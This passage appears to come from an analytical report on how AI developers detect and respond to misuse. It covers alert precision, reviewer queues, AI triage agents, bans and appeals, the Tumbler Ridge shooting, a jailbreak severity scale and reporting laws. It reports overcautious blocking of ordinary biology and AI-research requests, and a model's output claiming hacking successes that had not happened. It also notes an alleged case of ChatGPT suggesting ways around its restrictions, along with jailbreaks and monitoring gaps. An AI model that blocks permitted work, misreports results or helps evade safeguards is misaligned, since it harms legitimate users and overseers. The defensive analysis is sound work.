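Anthropic examined the network's activity during those two weeks, which doesn't show how long it had been running. The total number of victims may be far higher than 25,000, and Anthropic gives no estimate of the money they lost. The delay is easier to understand here than in the hacking cases because the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. Nothing in a single conversation revealed that the user was paying to talk to someone they believed was real.

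A few attackers were stopped much sooner. Anthropic reports that in October 2024 its automated checks banned two of a North Korean group's four new accounts almost as soon as the group created them, and that the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. But other companies had already published the internet addresses the group was using, so this case is weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic would detect attackers whom nobody has identified before.

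Even fast detection may come too late to stop someone from using malware written with an AI model. A Russian-speaking developer's programs appeared on VirusTotal, a public site for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic took this as a possible sign that the developer was already using them. But a developer may also upload malware to see whether antivirus software recognises it, so the upload could have been a test rather than a sign of an attack.

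### What doesn't carry over from network security

The two fields start counting from different events. Suppose an attacker begins writing tools with an AI assistant on 1 March and breaks into a hospital on 11 March. The assistant's developer recognises the misuse on 21 March and warns the hospital on 25 March. The developer's time to detection is 20 days, counted from the first misuse, and the hospital's dwell time is 14 days, counted from the break-in.

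The difference can also make the developer look better than it should. An attacker might break in without AI, copy the patient records and only then ask an assistant to sort them. A developer that notices within an hour has an excellent time to detection, even though the attacker had copied the records before using the assistant.

After a network intrusion, investigators examine logs, files and the memory of infected machines. If these survive, they can often establish when and how the attacker got in. An AI provider has records of what the attacker asked and what the model answered. But Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude, so it may not know what the attacker did beforehand or with another company's model.

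Under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, records would cover all three weeks of the stolen-key case but only about one month of a nine-month campaign, because older records would have been deleted.

The information a provider does see may be false. Attackers lie about who they are, and in the GTG-1002 case the model's output described successes that hadn't happened. Anthropic had to confirm which of the roughly 30 targets the group had breached. Some of the ShinyHunters suspects claimed they could control the current in home electric-car chargers, which Anthropic reports only as a claim. To find out whether a hospital's files are missing, the provider has to ask the hospital, which can check directly.

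The biggest difference is in the response. A hospital's security team can disconnect an infected machine, reset passwords and delete the attacker's tools. An AI provider can close accounts, cancel keys and warn people, but it can't remove an intruder from somebody else's network. Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 had passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. The ShinyHunters suspects created new credentials inside their victims' systems to get back in after a password change. In both cases the attackers could continue without Claude, so R, the response time, ends only when the victims shut them out.

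Sometimes no victim could do this. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a phone-surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on the service's own computers with local AI models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which interrupted further development but left the system working.

AI providers do have some advantages over victims. They may see an attack while the attacker is still planning it, before a victim has anything to detect. They can also see that one user is attacking 30 organisations, each of which would notice only its own intruder. When a provider warns these organisations, it shortens the dwell time in their networks, and Mandiant would count the case among the 34 per cent in which an outsider told the victim.

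This early view does not guarantee early detection. Anthropic found many accounts used by North Korean IT workers through public reporting and tips from other companies. About 80 per cent of these workers' use of Claude was consistent with already having a job. By the time Anthropic found them, many had presumably passed job interviews and started work.

### Whether the cases show a typical time to detection

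Anthropic's reports can't support a developer's claim that it usually catches attackers within, say, two weeks. Anthropic chose the September 2026 cases because they were notable or new, and states that they "aren't typical misuse". The reports also leave out everyone Anthropic failed to detect. Even for the attackers it selected, most of the dates needed to calculate a median are missing.

A Russian team began using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones in mid-May 2026. The report covers only activity that Anthropic disrupted by August, so detection and response together took at most about 15 weeks and may have taken only a few days.

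The other case is a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites with articles written by Claude. The agency set up most of the social media accounts that promoted them in June and July 2025. Anthropic writes that it detected signs of coordination on 11 September, when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. The report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so if Anthropic noticed these signs that day, at least 11 weeks passed before it stopped the operation. The wording could also mean that the articles date from 11 September and Anthropic discovered them later. Anthropic considers this an early disruption because hardly any real readers had found the sites, although the network had published at least 8,913 articles.

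The reports are better evidence against optimistic claims. A developer can't assume that it will stop every attacker within a few days when one used a stolen key for three weeks, another used several stolen keys for a month and a third kept up a campaign for nine months. The cases also provide real values for H that a safety case might otherwise have to guess. Several attackers went from first access to theft in hours, so an argument about hacking that allows a week for detection must explain why the attackers it considers would be slower.

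To support a figure for how long attackers typically operate before they are stopped, a provider would need to publish the dates of the first misuse, the first alert, a person's first recognition of the misuse, and the attacker's last access for every case in a defined group. It would also need to record how much harm had occurred by each date. The Dutch institute published most of its times for a single attack within two months. Anthropic could start with the 832 banned hacking accounts that Guru and colleagues classified, since it already has enough detail to give each account a risk score.

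## False alarms and the capacity to review them

The time to detection depends partly on how many people the developer employs to read alerts, because alerts about attackers wait in the same queue as the far more numerous false alarms.

### Why most alerts are false

Precision, the share of alerts that are real misuse, follows from Bayes' rule:

precision = b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of accounts that belong to attackers), c is the share of those accounts that the detector catches, and f is the false-positive rate.

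Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, 100 of them malicious, and each week its detector flags 95 per cent of the malicious accounts and 0.1 per cent of the others. The detector then produces 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones a week, a precision of 0.94 per cent. Reviewing all 10,095 alerts at 15 minutes each takes about 2,500 hours, so the developer needs about 84 reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on alerts.

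Catching all 100 malicious accounts would raise precision to only 0.99 per cent. For half the alerts to be real, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate about a hundredfold, to one honest account in 105,000.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) made this argument about computer networks. He imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it raised 100 false alarms a day, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Several detectors of the time had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

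The detector in the 10-million-account example is also much better than those in published tests of AI misuse. The best detector Brown and colleagues tried on users' histories had an AUC of 0.86. If its scores for malicious and benign accounts follow bell curves of equal spread, it would catch only about 6 of the 100 malicious accounts at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

### What security teams experience

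Security operations centres, the teams that watch companies' networks for attacks, have dealt with false alarms for decades. Their workloads vary widely. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest near 1,000, but cites other reports of well over 10,000. Some of this variation probably comes from whether people count alerts before or after software filters them.

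*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses four years of unfiltered data from a nine-person team at an American supercomputing centre. One network monitoring tool produced 115 million alerts, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. On the quietest days, nine people each working eight hours would have had 11 seconds per alert. Only about 0.01 per cent of the alerts were connected with a successful attack.

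Of the successful attacks it knew of, the team still detected about two-thirds on the same day, so a large number of alerts doesn't always make detection slow. Software helped by automatically blocking some suspicious connections. But four of the 11 successful attacks in those four years were undetectable from the tool's alerts, despite how many it produced.

About half of the alerts were benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches an event that has a legitimate explanation. The term comes from an analyst whom Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed for *99% False Positives*. The 99% figure is another analyst's estimate for one team, and the interviews suggest that most such false alarms are benign triggers. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database command that attackers use to delete data. The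 analysts couldn't turn the rule off because a real attack would look the same.

Many false alarms about AI misuse are probably of this kind. To clear a professional tester who asked for help breaking into a server, a reviewer has to find out who the tester is and whether the server's owner agreed to the test. So better classifiers alone will not eliminate the review work.

Alert fatigue occurs when reviewers face more false alarms than they can handle. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) measures it by the share of alerts left undecided, the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift, and the false-positive rate. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool spotted the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to staff in Minneapolis, who ignored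 it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off.

Reviewers also make mistakes about the alerts they do read. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from that centre. The employees decided correctly in 83 per cent of cases, though they could seldom justify their decisions correctly. If a developer's reviewers were right 83 per cent of the time about guilty and innocent accounts alike, they would confirm 79 of the 95 true alerts and about 1,700 of the 10,000 false ones. Only about 4 per cent of the confirmed cases would be real. Twelve people are too few to give a reliable error rate, but even with a 5 per cent error rate, the confirmed cases would include more than five innocent accounts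 for every guilty one.

### How the queue delays detection

In the simplest model of a queue, alerts arrive at random times, one reviewer takes them in order, and the length of a review varies randomly around an average. If the reviewer is busy for a share u of their working time, the average wait before a review begins is:

wait = u / (1 − u) × average review time

At a load of 80 per cent, the wait is 4 review times, or one hour if a review takes 15 minutes. At 95 per cent it is 19 review times, or 4 hours 45 minutes. At 99 per cent it is nearly 25 working hours. A manager who raises the load from 80 to 95 per cent to reduce reviewers' idle time makes each alert wait almost five times as long.

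Alerts wait much less at the same load when a large team shares one queue, because a reviewer is usually about to finish. The formula is still realistic for specialised alerts, such as those only the developer's one virologist can judge.

When alerts arrive faster than a team can read them, the backlog keeps growing. If the developer in the example hires 80 reviewers instead of 84, they clear 9,600 alerts a week, 495 fewer than arrive. After ten weeks, a new alert waits three and a half days. After a year, it waits about 19 days, although the detector still flags 95 per cent of attackers in every test. A safety case that reports only how quickly the software raises an alert would leave out this delay.

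Averages also hide surges in alerts. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) tries to forecast them so that managers can bring in extra analysts. An attacker could cause a surge on purpose. Axelsson mentions old advice to burglars to work on an alarm system during business hours, when guards are used to false alarms. On an AI service, someone could open throwaway accounts and send borderline requests from all of them. If reviewers were already busy 80 per cent of the time, a 25 per cent increase in alerts would fill the rest of their time.

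### Choosing which alerts to read

Few developers would hire 84 people to find 95 attackers. The obvious alternative is to raise the detector's alert threshold. The table shows the effect in the same example, again assuming bell curves of equal spread.

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Reviewers needed | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.94% | 84 | 5 |
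| 0.01% | 85 | 1,000 | 7.8% | 9 | 15 |
| 0.001% | 68 | 100 | 40% | 2 | 32 |

The higher threshold in the middle row is attractive because it saves the developer 75 reviewers, though it misses ten more attackers. If the developer can afford only nine reviewers, it would even find more attackers at the higher threshold. Nine people could find nearly all 85 there. At the lower threshold, reading alerts in random order, they would get through about a tenth of them and find about 10 attackers.

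However, the extra attackers that a higher threshold misses are the ones who looked most like ordinary users, and they may be the most careful. A safety case has to count them as undetected rather than detected late. If the developer raises its threshold to cope with a backlog, its average time to detection may fall while it stops fewer attackers.

Triage, or deciding which alerts to review and in what order, can use more information than the detector's own score. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) ranked network alerts by signs such as how rare an alert was and how many different rules the same machine had set off. Analysts would then read from the top until their time ran out. Across eight datasets, this ranking averaged an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by the severity written into each rule.

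With 17 reviewers, the developer in the example could read a fifth of its 10,095 alerts. If the reviewers read alerts in random order, they would find about 19 attackers. Ranking the alerts first would raise that to about 46 with an AUC of 0.72, or about 83 with an AUC of 0.92. These figures assume that rankings work as well on AI users as on networks, which nobody has shown.

The developer could also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes policies based on waiting times. If the developer acted only on accounts flagged two weeks in a row, and the detector's errors were independent, about 90 attackers and only 10 honest users would remain. This would delay action by a week. Real errors aren't independent, however, because the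 professional tester will probably be doing the same work next week and could be flagged again.

### Letting AI read the alerts first

Anthropic already uses AI for much of this work. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes detection and enforcement systems that run on classifiers built from Claude models. An AI system could also investigate each alert and pass only the suspicious ones to people.

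Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues tested this in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), using 1,247 network alerts, of which 225 came from a simulated attack. An AI agent started from one alert, searched the surrounding logs and decided whether to dismiss it or send it to an analyst. Five common designs dismissed 40 to 70 per cent of the attack alerts. The agents often took an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless, even though they might have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

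Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second argues against it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. The system missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts and, judging by its published scores, passed on only about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless ones.

With those error rates, the developer in the example would send its reviewers about 210 alerts a week instead of 10,095. Two people could read them, and the alerts would still cover 92 of the 100 attackers. With the best of the five common designs, they would cover only about 57. First-pass review by AI can therefore make a detect-and-respond argument practical or undermine it, depending on how often the AI misses attackers, which the developer has to measure.

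The test was easier in one respect than detecting real misuse, because two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that passed on only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 98 per cent of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The test is therefore weak evidence about cases in which attackers and honest users set off the same rule. The failure of the five common designs is more worrying because the test was easier in this way.

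Small tests can also be misleading. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one set and caught 4 of 5 attacks in another. Five attacks are too few to tell whether the model misses 5 per cent of attacks or 40 per cent. It made no mistakes on 80 harmless alerts, but its true error rate on such alerts could still be nearly 4 per cent. At that rate, it would pass about 370 of the 10,000 false alerts to reviewers.

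### Wrongful bans and lost privacy

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2026). A 15-minute human review of each would have required about 3,650 full-time reviewers, so software presumably made most of the decisions. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so dangerous misuse may account for very little of it.

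Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. That is about 11 per cent of appeals, up from about 3 per cent in the first half of 2025, when the same page (2025) reported 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals. The reversals amount to only 0.4 per cent of the 2026 bans, but the error rate may be higher, because many wrongly banned people may never appeal and Anthropic may have rejected some valid appeals. As a rough comparison, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that online platforms in the EU reversed about 30 per cent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested internally, though most of those decisions concerned very different services.

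OpenAI said that in 2024 trained staff typically reviewed violations that could lead to an account's termination, and that a person read each appeal. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* notes that users in the EU can also challenge some decisions out of court. But an outside body needs evidence to check a decision, and the Appeals Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that platforms don't supply the necessary content in the great majority of disputes over suspended social media accounts. An AI developer might also fail to supply evidence if it has deleted the conversations or doesn't want to reveal how its detector works.

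Honest users can lose access even without a ban. For its models with strong hacking abilities, OpenAI may temporarily limit access while it reviews suspicious activity, and it warns that this will occasionally affect legitimate security research. This stops an attacker before anyone has read the alert, but it also locks out innocent researchers for as long as their cases wait for review.

Review intrudes on users' privacy even when it clears them. In the example, staff would read the conversations of about 10,000 honest users every week. If false alarms were random, an honest user would have about a 5 per cent chance of being reviewed in any year. In practice, staff would repeatedly review the same people, such as virologists, security testers and crime novelists.

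### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

As a safety margin, Fable 5's classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic deliberately made this margin "much larger than in any prior launch" and accepted that this would mean more false positives.

Anthropic sorts hacking requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. It intends to block the first two categories, although high-risk dual-use requests include ordinary work for professional testers. It also blocks a large share of low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Blocking these gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may reach only low-risk requests. Anthropic thinks this happened with the Amazon researchers' technique.

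The margin was even wider in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday health questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. An August update reduced blocked biology queries by about 85 per cent, but the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Legitimate research does overlap with dangerous work, since making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

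Anthropic usually passes blocked requests to a weaker model, so a student with a question about cells loses little, but a drug researcher loses the abilities they needed. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards also affected independent testers, cutting Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93 to 56 per cent.

Anthropic's separate limits on AI research were at first invisible to users. After researchers objected, the company made the limits visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". Hidden limits also deprive the developer of error reports, because people can't report a mistake if they don't know that a safeguard has affected them.

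A wide margin is suitable for blocking messages, but a developer needs a much stricter threshold for sending conversations to a reviewer, because each one takes time to read. Tech Jack Solutions repeats an early figure from Anthropic that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions triggered a switch to the weaker model. At 4 per cent, a service with a million sessions a day would have 40,000 to review, which would take 10,000 hours a day at 15 minutes each.

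### Blocking, reviewing and banning

The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Let C be the cost of acting against an honest user and B the harm prevented by acting against an attacker. If p is the chance that the user is an attacker, blocking or banning is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

p > C / (B + C)

A review costs the same whoever the user is, so it is worthwhile when p is greater than C / B. The amounts below are invented.

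| Action | Cost of a mistake | Harm prevented if the user is an attacker | Worthwhile if the chance of misuse exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a message | $1, for a weaker answer | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Reviewing a conversation | $15, for staff time and lost privacy | $10,000 | 0.15% |
| Banning an account | $500, for lost work and access | $10,000 | 4.8% |

The alerts in the main example have a precision of 0.94 per cent, which justifies a review but not an automatic ban. If a reviewer who is right 83 per cent of the time confirms an alert, the chance that the account is malicious is still only about 4.4 per cent, slightly too low for a ban. Confirmation by a second, independent reviewer with the same accuracy would raise it to about 18 per cent, but both reviewers would confirm only about 65 of the 95 true alerts.

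For a biological weapon, B might be billions of dollars, and the formula would then justify banning people on almost no evidence. Anthropic used similar reasoning to block nearly all biology at launch, but a mistaken block usually meant a weaker answer. Bans are harder to justify this way, because an honest biologist who is banned loses the tool altogether, while a determined attacker can open another account, so the ban may prevent much less harm than the formula assumes.

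## What must happen after an alert

A correct ban achieves little if the attacker opens another account and carries on. The timing calculation used earlier treats an attacker as stopped once the developer has detected them and responded before the deadline, which assumes that the response works. Without that assumption, there is a third factor:

P(attack prevented) = P(detected) × P(in time, given detection) × P(response works, given that it is in time)

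If a developer detects 80 per cent of attacks, acts in time against 90 per cent of those, and ends the attack half the time when it does, it prevents 36 per cent of attacks. A safety case that reports only the detection rate omits the 44 per cent of attacks that are detected but not prevented, more than twice the 20 per cent that go undetected.

### The steps of a response

The times below are rough estimates, because developers publish few real ones.

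| Step | Who acts | How long it may take | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the misuse | Reviewers, then investigators in hard cases | Minutes to days | The reviewer believes a cover story |
| Suspend access | Software or enforcement staff | Minutes | The attacker already has what they need |
| Find linked accounts | Investigators | Hours to weeks | The accounts have no payment details or devices in common |
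| Warn victims | Investigators and lawyers | Hours to weeks | Nobody can identify the victim, or the warning sits in an unread inbox |
| Tell the authorities or other providers | Legal and policy staff | Hours, if they already have a contact | The case falls below the threshold, or the recipient can't act on it |
| Repair the safeguard | Engineers | Days to months | The repair blocks one version of the jailbreak but not the next |
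| Prevent return | Software and identity checks | As long as the person might come back | The person uses a new name or a stolen key |

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes most of these steps. Trained staff read a flagged conversation in context. If they find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately, which may include banning the user's other accounts and trying to stop new ones. It investigates further when a case suggests serious real-world harm, and notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others.

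The step that ends the response time depends on the attack. Suppose an analyst recognises that a user is breaking into a hospital's network. Confirming this takes four hours, and banning the user takes a minute. Identifying the hospital takes another day, reaching its security team takes a day more, and the hospital then needs two days to shut the intruder out. The developer could report a response time of four hours, even though the attacker could do damage for just over four days.

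The steps can also conflict. An attacker can tell from a quick ban that somebody has noticed, and may switch to accounts the developer hasn't found. Waiting until investigators have found every account avoids this but lets the attack continue. Anthropic took a middle course with the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, banning accounts as it identified them during the ten days it took to map the campaign.

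### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. She also injured about two dozen people. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the user's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account, but it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" and did not refer the case to the police. Its system for spotting banned users who return missed the user's second account. OpenAI found that account only after the user's name became public,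 and then gave it to the police.

The ban came at least 225 days before the attack, so the response was early enough if timed by the ban. But the ban did not stop the attack or her use of ChatGPT, so the response failed on the third factor, whether it works.

Software flagged the account, people read the alert, and OpenAI enforced its rules. The process then failed in two ways that need different remedies. OpenAI did not recognise her second account. If it had, its reviewers could have looked at her again, knowing about the earlier ban. OpenAI also did not refer the case to people who could have visited her home and asked about weapons.

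Nobody can know whether either would have prevented the attack. British Columbia's government asserts that "one telephone call" to the national police could have prevented it, according to Owen's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). There was time to call, but it is unclear what the police would have done.

It is also disputed whether OpenAI's rule was wrong or the company applied it badly. O'Leary's letter suggests the rule was wrong. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. However, The Next Web (2026) reports that about a dozen employees read the conversations and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders applied a "higher threshold".

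The victims' lawsuits allege that investigators found a credible threat and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. If the allegation is true, looser criteria will help only if the company also changes who has the final say.

O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today. That is reassuring about this one case, but she wrote it knowing how the case ended. To find out how the new criteria perform, OpenAI could apply them to every account it banned for violence in June 2025 and count the referrals. Rechecking old bans whenever the criteria change would also be worthwhile. The letter says work on the new criteria began "several months ago", so some changes may have come before the attack, but it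 doesn't mention any review of earlier cases.

The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT made the Tumbler Ridge attack more likely, but this hasn't been established. If it didn't, a safety case about uplift could still hold, because OpenAI would have failed to pass on a warning but would not have added to the danger. A developer that tells the public its monitoring protects them is promising more than not to add to the danger.

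### Why a developer might set a high threshold

OpenAI said it did not report the account because "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for example if police arrived unannounced. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, call this concern "not entirely unreasonable" but object to a company settling the matter alone. They are also wary of mandatory reporting, because it would require companies to watch and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits poorly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and because it would apply only when harm was already imminent.

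The problem is worse when attackers are rare, as it is for any alert. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with disturbing talk of violence, and ten of those users go on to attack someone. If the developer refers them all, police will visit 999 harmless people for every dangerous one. By the rule used earlier for bans, referring them all is worthwhile only if a visit to a real attacker prevents about 1,000 times as much harm as a mistaken visit causes. If the police can stop only one attacker in ten, the attack has to be about 10,000 times as bad as a mistaken visit. A school shooting may well be that bad, but a threatened fist fight isn't. The right threshold therefore depends on what the police can do with a referral as well as on how accurate the reviewers are.

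Reporting can also make people less candid. Al-Sibai describes users' anger when OpenAI disclosed that it scans conversations and may contact the police. If someone with violent thoughts stops mentioning them to ChatGPT, they will no longer see its suggestions for getting help, and no reviewer will see the warning signs.

AI companies already report some material in bulk. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. But an image of child abuse is illegal in itself, whereas deciding whether to report a violent conversation requires predicting what the user will do. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), points out that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear. But Tim Marple, a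 former member of OpenAI's investigations team, thinks the case shows a need for mandatory reporting laws.

The arguments for a high threshold are good arguments against sending police to thousands of homes, but a much weaker defence of missing the second account, since OpenAI could have kept its threshold and still watched for her return. There are also options between a ban and a call to the police. OpenAI can already notify parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's if reviewers see signs of acute distress. In April it was preparing a similar feature for adults, who would choose the person to be notified.

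### Lawsuits, inquiries and a Canadian bill

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Turki's *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026). Seven families sued in federal court in San Francisco that month. Thirty more people who were at the school also sued in September, as did the provincial government.

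In December, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to release the attacker's conversations with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The conversations could help settle how explicit the warning signs were. The same article repeats an allegation that ChatGPT suggested ways around its safety restrictions after the first ban. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is challenging the commissioner's demand for documents in court.

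It is uncertain whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the account, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June, partly in response to the shooting. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault says the bill would require companies to describe any protocols for escalating serious risks to the police and disclose how often they use them. Fines could reach 5 per cent of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026).

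Publishing these protocols would let outsiders compare companies' thresholds, but it wouldn't by itself determine where a company should set its own. Department of Justice Canada's legal review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. The bill was still before a parliamentary committee in early December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

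### How severity ratings set the urgency

A developer can't treat every alert as an emergency, so it needs a way to decide which ones justify waking people up. The draft scale that Anthropic has been writing with its partners, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), does this for jailbreaks. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four axes:

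- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different attack tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a running attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which staff can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a fix is unlikely soon, or if the jailbreak has already revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

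The developer has to attach a response deadline to each rating level and give somebody the authority to meet it. For example, if a jailbreak is rated CJS-4, the engineer on duty might have an hour to switch off a feature and be allowed to do so without asking a manager, while a CJS-1 jailbreak might wait for the next classifier update. Weaponisation and discoverability matter most for the deadline because, as Anthropic notes, they describe how quickly a jailbreak can become a real-world problem.

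The discoverability score can mislead when the developer finds a jailbreak in its own logs. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero, which makes sense if a trusted researcher reported it in confidence. But if an attacker is already using it, the difficulty of finding it no longer protects anyone, and staff would have to remember to raise the level.

The scale also rates jailbreaks rather than the people using them. A hacker halfway through a hospital's network may need to be stopped within minutes, even if their jailbreak adds nothing to what public tools can do. The risk score that Guru and colleagues gave to banned accounts is closer to what a developer needs, but it would have to work during the attack.

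It is harder to decide what to compare the model with. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. That score makes sense for one jailbreak, but the comparison also includes other companies' AI models. If every developer compares its model with the others, all their jailbreaks could score close to zero while attackers get far more help than they had a few years ago.

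OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, avoids this drift for biological and chemical threats by comparing a model's help with what the tools available in 2021 could provide. The drawback is that a fixed baseline eventually overstates a model's contribution, because it counts help that people can get anywhere.

In the dispute over Fable 5, much weaker models could reproduce the Amazon researchers' demonstration, so the finding would presumably have been CJS-0 on Anthropic's own scale, but the government restricted Fable 5 because of it. A shared scale would have settled the dispute only if both sides had first agreed on a baseline to compare Fable 5 with.

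### Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, both set reporting deadlines. The Californian deadlines below are from the law as enacted in 2025.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
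| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model itself | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

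California's 15-day report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and its 24-hour report goes to a suitable authority such as the police. Under the EU Code, developers report to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They also send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

These reporting deadlines do little to protect the first victim. They start when the developer learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long detection takes, and most of the triggers are harms that have already happened. A report can still protect later victims, for instance if a regulator warns other developers about the same technique. A developer can count that benefit in its safety case, but it shouldn't cite a legal deadline as evidence that it will contain an attack in time.

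SB 53 also sets a high bar for misuse. The relevant kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and that involves certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon. The Tumbler Ridge attack fell below that scale. The EU Code's bar is much lower, because one death is enough if the model led to it directly or indirectly. But neither rule would have required a company to call the police about a threatening user who hadn't yet hurt anyone.

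OpenAI's framework explains how the company intends to meet both sets of duties. The company has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which covers more kinds of incident than the law does. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then decide whether the event counts as an incident, rate its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams contain the incident and investigate its root cause, scope and impact. OpenAI then makes longer-term repairs and, if needed, holds a retrospective.

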